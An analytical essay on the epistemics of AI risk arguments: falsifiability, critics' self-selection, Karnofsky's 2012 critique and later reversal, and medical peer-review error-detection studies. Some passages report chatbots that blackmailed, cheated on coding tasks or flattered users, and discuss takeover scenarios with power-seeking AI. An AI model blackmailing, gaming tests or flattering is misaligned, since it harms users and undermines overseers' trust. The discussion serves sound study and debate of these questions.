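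The Bayesian formula also needs the missing detection rate, so this objection does not favour either side. Without that rate, a Bayesian can average over several possible values and will usually give the argument some credit. Mayo, however, expects whoever cites a test to show that it was a good one, so she gives an argument no credit for surviving a discussion of unknown quality.

Mayo's standard may be too high for any general theory. Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, points out that Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests that it would also have passed if Einstein's theory were true, because the instruments of the time could not detect the difference. By Mayo's definition those tests were not severe, even though nobody had yet thought of Einstein's theory. Roberts constructs a similar rival to any general theory by supposing that the theory holds wherever people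 have tested it but fails where some unknown quantity passes a critical level.

Mayo answers that scientists can still test severely for particular errors. Roberts doubts that this always works, because even the narrower tests depend on assumptions, but the approach suits the criticism of arguments quite well. A logician who checks whether "goal-directed" changes its meaning between two premises would probably notice if it did. If the logician reports no change, that is good evidence against that error, but not evidence about whether the premises are true.

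### Arguments that may be untestable

Critics often say that no test could refute AI risk arguments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett and his colleagues founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

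Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand to see a hostile superintelligence before they believe the argument.

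Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the behaviour of existing AI. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of chatbots that blackmailed, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users, and say their theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Yet they dismiss friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness, since a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They add that blackmail and flattery are human vices, and so are not evidence of an alien mind.

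Cheating that developers tried to train away reveals more about a model than politeness that they trained in, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But that doesn't show that the drives behind the cheating are alien. To use these cases as a test of their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say in advance which behaviour would count against it.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. defends the book against the essay point by point. S.K. says that some chatbots have become obsessed with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive. S.K. also finds the absence of AI plots to kill everyone unsurprising, because no existing system could take over or survive without people, so none would gain by trying. To reject the argument, S.K. says, critics would have to show that such powerful beings are impossible, that developers can make them safe by testing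 weaker systems, or that good behaviour in weak systems easily carries over to strong ones.

That list partly answers the charge, since researchers can at least begin to study how well good behaviour carries over. Another of S.K.'s replies is less helpful. S.K. says that even if AI systems had human drives, making them safe could be as hard as keeping Germans from embracing Nazism. The danger would then remain whether the drives were alien or human, so evidence about which kind they are could not refute the claim of danger.

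Popper allowed people to rescue a theory from awkward evidence if the rescue led to new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws, proposed an unseen planet and worked out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. A defender of an AI risk argument who says that dangerous behaviour will appear only in more capable systems could likewise state which capabilities matter and what should change first.

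Readers of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to its standard of evidence. One replied that many AI risk arguments are logical rather than empirical, and that there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only in very capable systems. Another wanted critics to answer the best version of the argument, not just the one in the book. A third responded that a version without alien preferences would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If defenders change an argument whenever someone attacks it, it will survive because no refutation is ever counted against it.

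The charge applies to the claim in some parts of the argument and to its wording in others. The book's title makes a definite claim, which would be false if someone built a superintelligence and humanity survived, but nobody can safely run that test. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people can test ideas only before AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work on the first try. This has the same form as Roberts's recipe, with systems behaving well at every level anyone has tried and differently beyond it. Better wording would not remove that difficulty, which also affects the opposite claim that the safety of today's systems will last.

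The premise about training, by contrast, could be made testable. Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict", and they could say how successful developers' forecasts of a new model's behaviour would have to be to prove them wrong. Popper thought that an untestable theory could become testable in this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example was Copernicus's theory of a sun-centred universe, which made no refutable predictions until later astronomers worked out how to test it. Mayo likewise prefers to ask whether an inquiry into a theory is scientific, rather than whether the theory itself is.

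Critics can challenge premises that experiments cannot yet test. The book compares AI training to evolution, which gave humans desires that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can adjust only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so the results of training should be easier to predict. A forum reader answered that developers steer training with a few simple rules, which would fit into DNA. Neither side has refuted the other, but either could turn out to be wrong.

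Barnett and colleagues also conclude that hidden hostile motives in current AI are implausible because there is no specific evidence of them. By Mayo's standard, that does not follow, since a poorly tested claim need not be improbable. Their inference is only as strong as the chance that evidence of such motives would have appeared by now if they existed, and S.K. gives a reason to think that chance is low.

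## The view that critics select themselves

People who defend an unusual claim often say that its critics have not engaged with the arguments, and that most people who have engaged with them agree. The economist Philip Trammell thinks we should expect this even when the claim is false, because people who find the first arguments unconvincing rarely go on to read the rest. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the core of Trammell's essay of the same name and applies it to AI risk.

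If Trammell is right, the detection rate varies between parts of an argument. Anyone who hears of the argument can object to its opening premises, but most people who consider the later ones have already accepted everything before them.

### Rounds of persuasion

Trammell describes a process that could apply equally to the claim that Sikhism is true and the claim that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who don't find it compelling enough leave. The rest explain what still bothers them, an advocate replies with a second round, and the process repeats. How compelling a round seems to a listener depends on its true strength and a random error that averages zero across listeners.

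Suppose listeners score each round out of 10 and leave once their average score falls below 5. Every round deserves a 4, but each time a random half of the listeners overrate it by two points and the rest underrate it by two. Of 10,000 people, 5,000 leave after the first round and 1,250 remain after the third. Those 1,250 know the case better than anyone who left, but they have all overrated it, giving every round a 6.

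If all 10,000 people had heard three rounds before deciding, the case would have persuaded the same 1,250, but they would have been one in eight among listeners who all knew it equally well. Trammell makes this point when he says that most people chosen at random and made to hear everything would remain unpersuaded.

But people who study the argument in depth also hear its weak parts, and if the claim is false they should eventually leave too. In the example, only about 225 of the 10,000 listeners remain after ten rounds, and in the long run nobody does. If every round deserved a 6 instead of a 4, half of the audience would still leave after the first round, but about 4,600 people would remain after the tenth, and nearly all of them would stay for good. A large group of believers who had heard ten rounds would therefore be evidence for the claim.

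This reply works only if listeners make independent errors in each round, because adding rounds corrects only for random error. If the people who overrate the first round share an assumption that makes them overrate all the others, 5,000 will stay however many rounds there are, whether the rounds deserve a 4 or a 6. For example, someone who assumes that a more intelligent system will always get its way will probably find that idea natural in every round that uses it.

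Some people who know the AI risk literature well don't accept the usual case. The Alignment Newsletter summarized four conversations that AI Impacts held with researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default". All four, including the newsletter's author, were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts had sought out optimists, so the interviews are not evidence of how common such people are, but they do show that some people who reject an early argument stay in the field anyway.

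### A chain of plausible steps

Trammell's second point concerns arguments with many steps, each of which seems plausible on its own. Suppose that 10,000 people start reading a five-step argument, and that each stops at the first step that seems wrong. Suppose also that 70 percent of readers would accept any given step, and that their judgments of different steps are independent.

| Step | Readers who reach it | Readers who reject it and leave |
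|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 4,900 | 1,470 |
| 4 | 3,430 | 1,029 |
| 5 | 2,401 | 720 |

About 1,681 readers accept all five steps, so 83 percent reject the argument. But 70 percent of the 2,401 who hear all of it believe it, as does everyone who continues past the fifth step.

The believers also seem to win every individual dispute. Whichever step a sceptic rejects, 70 percent of readers and every believer think the sceptic is wrong about it. Other sceptics offer little support, because someone who rejected the fourth step had already accepted the first three. Trammell calls the believers' position "extremely secure-feeling", since they know that most people who engaged with the argument agree with them and that almost nobody shares any particular sceptic's objection.

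These numbers would be the same whether or not the argument is sound. If all five steps are correct, 8,319 readers have wrongly rejected it. If the third step is false, the 1,470 readers who left at that step had a good reason, and 1,681 finished without seeing the problem.

The 83 percent who reject the argument aren't evidence against it either. If most readers are right about each step, separate majority votes on the five steps would correctly approve them all, even though only one reader in six accepts the whole argument.

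Readers are probably a little more likely to accept a true step than a false one. If only 60 percent would accept a false step, an argument with one such step would end up with 1,441 believers instead of 1,681. But to notice the difference, someone would have to count the people who started and record where each of them stopped. Anyone who asks only the people who accepted the final step will find complete agreement in either case.

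Filtering also makes it less likely that anyone will refute the later steps. Suppose one reader in 2,000 could refute a false step and would publish the refutation. If the first step is false, all 10,000 readers see it, and the chance that at least one refutes it is 99 percent. Only 2,401 readers reach the fifth step, so the chance falls to 70 percent if the false step is there.

Even that figure is probably too high, because readers who could refute the fifth step may be harder to convince of the first four. If they accept each of those four steps only half the time, the chance that anyone refutes the fifth falls to 27 percent. The likelihood ratio for survival is then about 1.4 for the fifth step, compared with about 150 for the first. An argument that nobody has refuted may therefore have been tested well in its early steps and hardly at all in its later ones.

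Noosphere89's readers asked whether people take arguments in order. One of them, Charlie Steiner, suggested that people pick up all the arguments at different rates and eventually get fed up with the subject, but thought this would make little difference. It would affect the detection rates just given, because some readers would reach a false fifth step before losing patience. Most of those who lost patience would still be people who found the case weak.

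### More than one route

A common reply is that catastrophe could come about in several independent ways, so a person who rejects one argument for AI risk has not rejected the others. Suppose there are three five-step arguments like the one above, with no steps in common. About 42 percent of readers would accept at least one of them if they read all three, compared with 17 percent for a single argument.

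This reply shows that someone who stopped listening after one line of argument has not judged the others. But the lack of criticism from that person isn't evidence for the other arguments either. If an advocate always starts with the same argument, most critics will leave before hearing the second or third.

The gain also depends on how much the routes overlap. If three routes share three of their five steps, only about 30 percent of readers would accept at least one, and adding more routes built on the same three steps could not raise that above 34 percent. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, suspects that AI risk is more like a chain than its proponents admit. For example, Sempere thinks that whether an AI would cause a great catastrophe and whether that catastrophe would lead to extinction need separate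 estimates.

Breaking the risk into stages, as Carlsmith has done, tends to produce lower estimates. Some people reply that the method is biased. Sempere would give some weight to that explanation, but also to the possibility that the low estimates are right because the risk really does require several things to happen. The social pressure in Sempere's circle was to attribute the low estimates to bias and forget about the other explanation.

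Gyges writes in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that an essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, on the "undefeatable" arguments for AI doom, makes a good case that having many arguments is no merit in itself. Gyges therefore tried to list only counterarguments that hardly overlap and whose failure would considerably strengthen the case for doom. People who argue that AI is dangerous could apply the same standard to their own arguments. The argument that AI will intensify harmful competition would probably pass, since it needs no premise about AI systems' goals. Two stories about how a power-seeking AI might defeat humanity would not pass, because both depend on the premise that AI systems seek power.

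### A bad beginning

In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, 1a3orn points out that a movement with a worse early stage should face fewer objections to its later ones. 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which someone sends emails promising a fortune in return for a small payment. The paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* explains that the emails are so hard to believe because an implausible story puts off most people at once, and the few who answer are those most likely to believe the rest.

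The same thing happens to the five-step argument if only 20 percent of readers accept its first step. The number of people who reach the fifth step falls from 2,401 to 686. If one reader in 2,000 could refute a false fifth step, and these readers are no more sceptical than anyone else, the chance that somebody refutes it falls from 70 percent to 29 percent. The less plausible first step therefore makes the final step more likely to go unrefuted, even though it makes the argument as a whole less plausible.

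An unpleasant author can drive critics away, just as an unbelievable premise can. If a leader is abrasive, fewer outsiders will read the work, and followers can then be impressed that nobody can refute it. Noosphere89 had assumed that everyone involved was trying to find the truth, and 1a3orn agrees that nobody has to plan any of this. Belief systems that happen to drive critics away early will last longer.

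A bad beginning can also drive people away from a sound argument. A commenter in the forum discussion *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* describes listing reasons to expect advanced AI soon, usually starting with the most important. As soon as one reason sounds dubious, listeners discuss only that one, and if they remain unconvinced, they reject the entire set. The commenter saw this too often in friendly, curious people to attribute it all to bias. Giving only the two best reasons might have worked better.

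A separate comment in the same discussion sketches a model that its author calls "silly". In it, people add up the arguments they hear but stop counting new ones once the running total falls below some level of plausibility. That would explain why people who have heard an absurd version of an idea stop listening to better versions. If the model is right, critics who left early may never have weighed the strongest reasons, so advocates can't treat their departure as a considered rejection or their later silence as consent.

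Some critics publish objections that don't address any step of the argument. *Defense against discourse* discusses an article by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who sorted futurists into social groups with different incentives. She described those who believe in a technological singularity and do not fear it as mostly young or middle-aged white men who have never been oppressed. Even if she was right about them, an article of this kind could not have exposed a false premise in an AI risk argument, so it increases the number of published critics without increasing the rate at which critics detect flaws.

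Believers may have trouble telling these cases apart because people who leave early seldom write down why. The philosopher Ballantyne also warns in *The Fog of Debate* that it is "distressingly easy" to misread how opponents think and how they react to our arguments. An advocate may remember that a critic had no answer when the critic had just got bored.

### Advocates without opponents

Trammell models who stays to hear a given set of arguments. Sempere is also uneasy about which arguments people discover and pass on. A small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about advanced AI, but Sempere thinks no community has worked as hard to find arguments against them.

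Members of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, compared the situation to religious apologetics. Many more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so even a fair-minded reader who weighs the available arguments may find that they favour Christianity. Libertarians and Marxists can have the same experience, because they have a list of answers to every common objection and their opponents often don't know their best points. One forecaster recalled needing some time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God, and then to understand why they fail. By this account, the proofs reassured the Dominican priests with doubts who were among Aquinas's readers.

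The imbalance sustains itself because of who chooses to work on the subject. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk must be below one in a million will not spend years arguing about it. The forecasters were especially worried about losing thoughtful people with relevant knowledge, such as neuroscientists who doubt that larger networks will be enough or engineers who find progress in machine learning slow. Their offhand objections would probably be weak, and the AI risk community would have good answers, but these critics might do much better if they had to work on their objections for years.

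Sempere has heard some confident advocates say that every newcomer rejects their theory for a different reason, and that they can convince each one, but only in a separate conversation. An advocate in the five-step example would find the same thing, because each sceptic has left at a particular step and the advocate has a prepared answer for that step. Sempere would prefer to put all the evidence on both sides together and weigh it once.

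Sempere also notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI risk community lives, often become more worried about AI. Sempere puts little weight on these conversions because people are more likely to adopt the beliefs of those around them, true or not, when they leave their usual surroundings, though they may also have heard better arguments there.

A possible reply is that the subject is now old enough for the imbalance in effort to matter much less. Suppose that each side has a fixed number of good arguments to find, and that a year of one person's work has a 5 percent chance of finding any given one. If believers have put in ten years of work and sceptics one, believers will have found about 40 percent of their arguments and sceptics 5 percent. If believers have put in 1,000 years and sceptics 100, the ratio is the same, but both sides will have found more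 than 99 percent.

That reply holds if sceptics do the same kind of work as believers. Much of the effort to rebut AI risk arguments has probably gone into conversations and opinion columns, which tend to turn up the objections that occur to people quickly. A hundred years of such work might never produce an objection that takes one person two years to develop. The age of the field is therefore good evidence that people have found the easy objections, but weaker evidence that they have found the hard ones. Anyone can now read the published arguments and judge them directly, which helps, but they are still choosing from what the two sides have written.

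The Samotsvety members themselves also acknowledged that a new and correct scientific theory would look the same from outside. It would have few supporters, they would know the arguments best, and most other scientists would not have bothered to study it. One forecaster remembered that defenders of evolution, who were right, had a large collection of prepared answers to creationists, much like those of the apologists. Selection effects therefore weaken one reason for believing a claim, that its supporters win the arguments, but they do not show that the claim is false.

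The forecasters suggested looking at other signs, such as whether people move toward one side as they become better informed. Surveys can supply some of this evidence, but they have the same dropout problem if the best-informed respondents are those who stayed because they agreed. A more useful study would follow people from their first contact with the arguments and keep surveying those who lose interest.

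Noosphere89 thinks the problem is worst in fields where a few exceptional people do most of the important work. There, a small group may hold an extreme view because of reasoning that outsiders cannot follow, or because selection has misled it, and it is very hard to tell which. A speaker quoted by Noosphere89 says that ability matters this much in mathematics and theoretical physics, but that machine learning depends more on experiments and engineering. If so, AI risk advocates have weaker grounds than theoretical physicists for saying that their critics could not understand them.

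Despite these worries, Sempere considers AI risk important and puts the probability of a catastrophe at around 10 percent, but thinks that estimates of 70 or 80 percent within our lifetimes are probably wrong. Noosphere89 accepts that an argument becomes more credible when its critics answer it badly, but expects the effect to be small because critics select themselves.

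## The view that weak criticism speaks for the argument

Raemon, a reader who replied to Noosphere89's post on self-selecting critics, came to take AI risk seriously partly by reading its critics. Raemon held back at first because the case was complicated and a clever arguer might have made it look convincing even if it was false. Over about four years, Raemon read the published replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and thought the critics "didn't seem to even understand or address the main points".

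A persuasive case is weak evidence for its conclusion, because a clever advocate can polish every step and leave out whatever doesn't fit. But the advocate doesn't write the replies, which is a good reason to read them. If the case has a serious flaw, its opponents have every reason to point it out, because no other objection would work as well. Similarly, a jury suspects there is no alibi when a defence lawyer spends the whole trial attacking a witness's manners and never mentions one. Bad replies can also be more informative than silence, since silence may only mean that nobody read the argument.

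Raemon has since found critics who do engage with most of the real points. None has persuaded Raemon that AI is safe, though some have suggested other ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it.

### When a bad reply is evidence

Bad criticism supports an argument only if a flawed argument would have been more likely to draw better criticism. Suppose an argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound, and five critics publish replies that all fail. The probability that it is sound rises to 72 percent if each critic read it carefully and had an independent 30 percent chance of finding any flaw, but only to 33 percent if each skimmed it and had a 3 percent chance.

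The replies help to show which kind of critic wrote them. People who skim an argument tend to misunderstand its main points, and Raemon found misunderstandings of this kind in the replies. The more the replies misunderstand the argument, the less they test it. Failed criticism is much better evidence for an argument when the critics state it correctly and attack a premise it needs, because they were in a position to find a flaw.

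Raemon also concluded, more modestly, that the bad replies were a reason to give less weight to the critics' opinions. This conclusion holds up better. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 30 percent chance of being sound, then hears that experts reject it and drops to 10 percent. If the experts turn out to have misread it, the reader should return to about 30 percent rather than go higher, because the bad replies have only removed a reason for doubt.

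Critics can also miss the main points because nobody has stated them clearly. Chris Hallquist tried to write about Hanson and Yudkowsky's long debate over how AI would develop, and complained that Yudkowsky's points were "not clearly articulated at all". Somebody else had started to summarize the debate, and the outline alone ran to 28 pages. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues still complained that there is "no standard argument to respond to".

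Other critics have little time, or reject the argument on general grounds without examining its steps. Readers who already find a premise obvious will think any objection to it misses the point.

### The critique of 2012

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People had kept asking him about the institute, and *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. The institute's own supporters admired the critique.

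Karnofsky understood the institute's case to be much like Grace's outline, plus the conclusion that the world needs a theory of how to make a superintelligent machine "Friendly", so that its goals fit what people want. He made three main objections.

One objection was that the proposed remedy was extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster from switching on the machine above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that it was Friendly. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

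Karnofsky also objected that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then takes that action, while a tool only displays the result. Google Maps, for example, ranks the possible routes and shows the best one, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked this way and that advanced AI probably could too.

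He also thought that the institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions and that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would most likely prove irrelevant.

Karnofsky did not claim to have refuted the institute's arguments, which he called "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible". His reason was that each objection had several possible answers and the institute had not said which it would defend. He also complained that when people rejected its arguments, the institute tended to blame their reasoning instead of re-examining its own.

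Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* became the most upvoted post in the history of the forum LessWrong. In the comments, people argued over why there had been so few critiques like it. Wei Dai, whom Karnofsky had quoted, warned that a remark by Yudkowsky could suggest that the institute had taken only two critics seriously in its history. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that criticisms of the institute were "usually dumb". Nick Beckstead agreed that critics often said wrong things, but thought the institute's unclear writing made good objections harder to produce. He said a lack of great critics probably meant that "we need to work on our arguments and their presentation", not that something was wrong with the rest of the world.

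Wei Dai added that other people on the forum had already made many of Karnofsky's criticisms. If so, good criticism seemed scarce partly because people had overlooked some of it. A good objection in a comment thread is easy to miss until someone prominent puts it in a long essay.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed with Beckstead. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), he answered the critique point by point. He accepted that Friendly AI would be very hard to build, but thought that not trying would be worse. He wrote that tools also had hidden dangers, and that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent, because agents are more powerful. A system administrator had similarly commented, from experience, that once a program answers questions reliably, its owner usually lets it act on the answers. Muehlhauser replied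 to the third objection that the world needed specialists in AI risk whichever scenario came about.

He conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague. It lacked the money and people to write clear answers to hundreds of objections, and nearly every critic raised a different one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, expected humans to merge with machines, while the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured AI that valued a certain kind of complexity.

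Karnofsky had made Raemon's inference in reverse. He had asked many of the institute's supporters why advanced AI would be an agent, heard no good explanation, and counted that against them. But a defence can be weak for the same innocent reasons as a criticism. According to Muehlhauser, the institute's researchers had worked out a great deal in conversation but had not found time to write it down.

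### The counterarguments that never appeared

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he now took AI risk much more seriously. By then he was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, and he made AI risk a major funding priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, attributes the change mostly to what he learned about experts. In 2012 he assumed that any important topic has a community of people who understand it. Since hardly any of them endorsed the institute's views, he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He guessed that the main counterargument was the distinction between tools and agents.

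Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed largely uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release in 2014 and thought its message very similar to the institute's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms uncompelling, and none that he saw used his distinction between tools and agents. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that the strong counterarguments did not exist.

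Karnofsky tested the hypothesis that experts were keeping a refutation to themselves by going to the people who would have had one. This was a better test than reading whatever replies happen to appear, and the experts' failure to produce a refutation is good evidence against the hypothesis.

Researchers' lack of a good reply is much weaker evidence that the argument is sound. Karnofsky gathered from his friends in the field that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, and researchers who have only just met an argument cannot have spent years failing to refute it. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody clearly qualified as an expert on the subject. If so, the researchers' disbelief in 2012 counted for little, and so did their lack of a good reply in 2015. Karnofsky could reasonably stop treating their disbelief as a reason for doubt,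 but he then had to judge the argument on other grounds.

Karnofsky had other reasons to think his objection was wrong. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, and thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also come to doubt that people could look inside an advanced system and follow its reasoning. He took AI researchers' failure to raise the objection as evidence against it too, but this is weak evidence because they had hardly considered the subject.

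He did not change his mind about everything, and still saw some potential in tools. His objection to staking the world on an untested proof also looks stronger than his objection about tools, and by 2017 MIRI itself was saying that a sensible plan should not require getting everything right on the first try.

Karnofsky's social circle also changed over the same years. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. He thought this had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind, and he called his reasons as a whole "far from conclusive".

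When an able critic changes sides, rightly or wrongly, the remaining critics are weaker on average. Anyone who surveyed the opposition after 2016 would have found it less impressive partly because Karnofsky had left it, so they should not count his conversion and the weakness of the remaining critics as separate evidence.

### Objections by rule of thumb

Many critics of the case for AI risk never examine its premises. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, listed eight rules of thumb that the case fails. By these rules, people who warn of technological doom have usually been wrong, the idea sounds like science fiction, its conclusion is extreme, and it has little to do with the AI systems that researchers know. The rules also hold that nobody can test the idea or say concretely how the disaster would happen, and that it is too far off for useful work now. Krueger considered the rules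 generally useful. Nobody has time to study every cause that somebody thinks is urgent, so it is unclear whether AI researchers should be expected to study this one.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used both kinds of criticism in a talk on superintelligence. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from 2017, sorts his points into 11 "inside-view" arguments about how AI would behave and 11 "outside-view" arguments about the kind of people and ideas involved. One of his inside-view arguments was that greater intelligence does not guarantee victory, since emus outmanoeuvred the Australian military when it tried to massacre them in the 1930s. Another was that an intelligent machine might lack ambition, like a brilliant roommate of his who did little but play video games. MIRI answered that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side and that companies have no commercial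 reason to build a lazy machine.

The outside-view arguments included claims that belief in superintelligence resembles a religion and encourages grandiose ideas. MIRI objected that such points work equally well against true and false claims. People can mock a clown just as easily for saying that two plus two is four as for saying that it is five, but they can show that his claim implies that zero equals one only if he is wrong. MIRI also imagined the crop scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone in history could credibly have said that, so someone relying on a rule of thumb would have dismissed him.

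MIRI is right that this kind of criticism does not locate a flaw, but the criticism can still be reasonable. Suppose 1,000 alarming arguments look convincing at first, ten of them are sound, and checking each one takes two weeks. Checking them all would take about 38 years, while someone who dismissed them all would be right 99 percent of the time. Dismissing such arguments is therefore a sensible rule for deciding whether to spend two weeks on an unfamiliar one, but it is no help in identifying the ten that are sound.

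MIRI accepts that an idea's resemblance to crankery is evidence against it, but "only to a point". It says that people who have heard the arguments need not give appearances much weight. Whether that is right depends on how well they can judge the arguments. Suppose ten of 1,000 arguments are sound, and a reader can reject 80 percent of the unsound ones after two weeks of study. The reader will still find 198 unsound arguments convincing, along with the ten sound ones. An argument that passes has about a 5 percent chance of being sound, so resemblance to crankery should still count for a great deal. It should count for less with a reader who hardly ever misses a flaw.

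Some of the rules are also better than others. The failure of past doomsday predictions is a fair reason to doubt forecasts of ordinary disasters, but it is weaker evidence against forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. "Too far off" was a better reason to ignore AI risk in 2012 than it is now. The complaint that nobody can test the argument is more useful, because it explains why a flaw might have gone unnoticed.

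A remark that AI risk sounds like science fiction could not have exposed a false premise, and neither could O'Neil's article about who the futurists are. Even a hundred such criticisms are therefore no evidence that the premises are true. A real attempt to find a false premise could begin with the five propositions that MIRI listed in its reply to Cegłowski. MIRI said it would be much more sympathetic to his view if it stopped believing any one of them. Two of them were that a machine could improve itself in a loop that doubles its abilities in weeks rather than years, and that a general problem solver would be easier to build without empathy than with it.

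## How often reviewers find a flaw that is there

Medical journals have measured how well reviewers find flaws by sending them papers with deliberate errors and counting how many of the errors they report.

### Errors planted on purpose

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, made up a paper about a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors and just under a quarter of the minor ones. Of those 203, 68 percent did not notice that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results, which is the error in these experiments most like an unsound argument.

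Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

The largest experiment, by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), also used the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers received three trial reports with the original authors' names removed and nine major errors added. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and also mentions five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30 percent.

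These experiments measure how often a reviewer reports a given error, which may differ from how often a reviewer would spot the only flaw in an argument. Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, because someone who has found three fatal mistakes may reject the paper without listing the rest. But a paper with nine major errors also gives them nine chances to find one. If a reviewer has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing each error, the chance of noticing at least one is 96 percent. A journal can therefore reject a very bad paper even though its reviewers miss most of its errors, but an argument with a single false premise gives reviewers only one chance to find a flaw.

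Reviewers also notice some errors more often than others, which the averages don't show. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were best at noticing biased randomization, in which something other than chance determines which patients get which treatment. Over 60 percent of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, so they must have missed some of the other errors much more often.

The share of errors that a group of reviewers finds depends on how much their findings overlap, as well as on how many errors each reviewer finds. Suppose a paper has nine errors and each reviewer finds three on average. If every reviewer finds the same three, extra reviewers add nothing. If each reviewer instead has an independent one-in-three chance of finding each error, ten reviewers would together find about 98 percent of the errors on average.

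### Training, blinding and seniority

Training hardly helped. Schroter and colleagues gave some of their reviewers a workshop or a self-teaching package after the first paper, with only small effects. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied widely between trials, so a modest benefit is still possible. The editors' article *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007) describes the effect of training in an earlier trial as small and short-lived.

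Hiding the authors' names did not help much either. Godlee and colleagues hid them from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, and neither significantly changed the number of weaknesses reported. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes one randomized trial in which blinding improved reviews and two larger trials that did not repeat the result.

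Good reviewers are also hard to pick in advance. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, followed 306 experienced reviewers for four years while editors rated their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted good reviews. The better reviewers tended to be less than ten years out of training or to work at a teaching hospital. An earlier study, however, had found that only training in epidemiology or statistics predicted good reviews.

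Editors' ratings don't count the errors reviewers found, but the result still casts some doubt on the claim that an AI risk argument must be sound because eminent people have read it. Readers' eminence may be a poor guide to whether they would have noticed a flaw.

### Published criticism

A flaw that a reader notices doesn't affect an argument's record until somebody publishes it. In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) found that 123 of 330 leading journals in 22 fields offered no way to publish a criticism of an earlier article. Where the others stated limits, these were typically 1,000 words and 12 weeks after the article appeared. *The New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of up to 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* allowed 250 words within two.

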